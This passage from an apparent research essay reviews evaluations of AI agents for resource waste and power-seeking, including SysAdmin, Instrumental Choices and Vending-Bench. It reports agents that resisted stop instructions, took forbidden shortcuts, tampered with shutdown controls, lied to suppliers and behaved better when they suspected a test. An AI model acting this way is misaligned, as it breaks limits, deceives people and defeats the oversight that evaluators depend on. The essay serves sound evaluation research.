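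An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. To check that the judge could recognise the behaviour, Azarm and colleagues told one model to acquire privileges and resist being stopped. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs. But the human reviewers read only a sample of the tasks the judge had not flagged, so the true rate could be higher.

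Taking more than a task requires could be waste or capture. Keeping administrator access after the task ends suggests capture because the access is still a resource, whereas collecting data that nobody will read suggests waste. Confusion can also look like capture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, about 5.6 per cent, but often it had seen the names of later tasks in the queue, guessed what they required and started on them without permission. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the flagged behaviour to hallucination.

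An agent can resist an instruction to stop even when it isn't trying to keep anything. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60 and 70 per cent of security alerts with instructions to abandon its task, although the alerts contained the correct code. Its stated reason was that the alerts arrived as user messages instead of system messages, so someone had stolen the code. Azarm and colleagues could not send that model a system message mid-conversation.

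*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the screening designs. Ten models attempted seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. One shortcut was to move credits from another team's budget without approval, and another was to tamper with shutdown controls to keep the agent's computer running. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the agent had done, so most of the scoring didn't depend on the agent's own account.

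Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Four of the versions, each with 210 runs, help to show why:

| Version | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, with the official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
| Permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

An agent trying to gain another team's credits for itself would have a reason to take them even when they didn't help with the task. The agents almost never took a useless shortcut, which suggests that they were trying to finish the task. The run records support this interpretation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that 83 of the 86 shortcuts served the assigned task, and in 74 of those 83 the agent had tried the official route first. Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference.

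This is the best evidence so far that such rule-breaking is mostly not capture, but one case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6 per cent, even if the runs are independent. Some of the shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance pause, also gave the agent nothing it could keep.

A small follow-up experiment resembles offering an easier route. Two Gemini models facing a blocked official route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the block. A reporting form would not have helped an agent whose goal was the resource itself. But a reminder of the policy also cut the number to 4, so the form may have worked by clarifying the rules.

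Tests of deliberate underperformance can show that an agent is withholding work, which is waste, but they can't identify capture unless they also vary what the agent could keep by scoring low. Rauba and colleagues give the example of an agent that underperforms to get access to resources. An evaluator could tell some agents that they will lose their permissions if they score high, and tell others that their permissions are safe whatever they score. If agents underperform only when their permissions are at risk, they are probably trying to keep them. *Propensities Please* showed that expected penalties can increase underperformance, but it did not isolate the effect of losing usable resources.

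### Running a business for a year

Most of these tests are short. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) is a longer one in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The best models at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. These failures were waste if an equally capable but better-behaved agent could have avoided them. Petersson also described the benchmark as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which they would need to do in many accounts of dangerous AI.

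Its successor starts the agent with $500 and scores only the bank balance after one simulated year, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, $16,484, and GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The gap doesn't measure misalignment, because the models may simply be less skilled.

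A high balance isn't evidence of capture, because the agent's instructions are to maximise the balance and the money belongs to the fictional company that employs it. If the agent secretly moved $1,000 out of the business, its score would fall by $1,000, just as if it had lost the money on bad orders. The benchmark's operators could detect the difference if they gave the agent somewhere to hide money and traced where the money went.

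The operators read the agents' messages and notes, and have found plenty of dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were the old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. The gains went to the business, so the agents cheated outsiders on their employer's behalf and kept nothing for themselves.

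When tracing resources, evaluators could also judge false accounts by Andon Labs' rule for identifying lies. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent that reports 200 spare hours just after reading that it has 800 is probably not doing so by mistake.

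*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with real money that Andon Labs began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while GPT-6.2 Astra's made none and lost an average of $89. Astra lost the least and so ranked first, partly because it spent so little. A ranking by profit can't distinguish thrift from inactivity, let alone waste from capture.

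| Test | Could it detect waste? | Could it detect capture? |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Not directly | Only a tendency to seek power within a game |
| *SysAdmin* | Partly, through unnecessary actions | Yes, if access outlasts the task |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Partly, through unfinished tasks | Yes, where the shortcut leaves something to keep |
| Underperformance tests | Yes | Only if they vary what a low score protects |
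| Vending-Bench 2 | Yes, but mixed with lack of skill | Only if operators trace the money |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Yes, but mixed with lack of skill | Yes, if operators trace the money for long enough |

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that agents behave in a test as they would at work, an assumption that is getting weaker. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

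Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of these traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had unintended flaws. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. If they hold up, a model could pass every test that looks like a trap and still exploit real opportunities to cheat.

Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how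 much.

An agent that suspects a test has an obvious reason to return a surplus, so this suspicion will tend to hide capture. It can also create waste. In Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the benchmark and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. 新智元 reports that the model placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Still, an evaluator who didn't read the transcripts might have concluded that the model was wasteful and harmless.

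Searching transcripts for suspicion catches only what agents write down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they can't tell how often agents suspected a test without mentioning it. A more direct check is to tell a random half of the agents in each arm that they are being tested. If that shrinks the difference between the arms, the difference measured in the other half is probably too small as well, because some of those agents will have guessed that they were being tested. Detecting a change as large as the original difference takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting the difference itself.

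The better solution may be for a company to offer the cheaper service at random during ordinary work, with real money and a real supplier. The agent could still suspect that someone was watching, but there would be no fake supplier for it to notice.

### Rare and slow capture

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators run few of them. Andon Labs averages five or six runs per model. If an agent stole in 5 per cent of runs, five runs would have a 23 per cent chance of including a theft. A one-year run of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so two arms of 280 runs each would cost about $58,000 with Sol or $454,000 with Astra.

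Detecting rarer behaviour takes even more runs. An evaluator who sees no theft in about 3,000 independent runs can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But running the same scenario 3,000 times tests only that scenario. *SysAdmin*'s 2,800 tasks were repeated attempts at the same ten, always in the same order. If an agent would steal only in unusual circumstances, evaluators would do better to try many scenarios a few times each. They can also look for the circumstances that make capture most likely, though a rate found that way is a poor guide to ordinary use.

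Slow capture is a separate problem, because even frequent thefts may be too small to notice. An agent that took $1 a day from its business would have about $3 after 77 hours. The losses of the 15 real businesses ranged from $18 to $503, so nobody would spot the missing $3 by comparing profits. A complete trace of the money could reveal the theft on the first day, so tracing is the best of the five designs for small, steady thefts.

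Tracing can't catch an agent that takes nothing until the opportunity is large enough. *SysAdmin* allowed 25 turns per task, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that future tests should cover days or weeks of work. Simulating time can shorten such tests. Vending-Bench 2, for example, fits a year into 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Evaluators could also start some runs at a later stage, with a store of credits that an earlier run appears to have left behind. An honest agent would report the store, and a wasteful one might ignore or squander it. If an agent hides the store or adds to it, the evaluator can see within hours behavior that might otherwise have taken months to appear.
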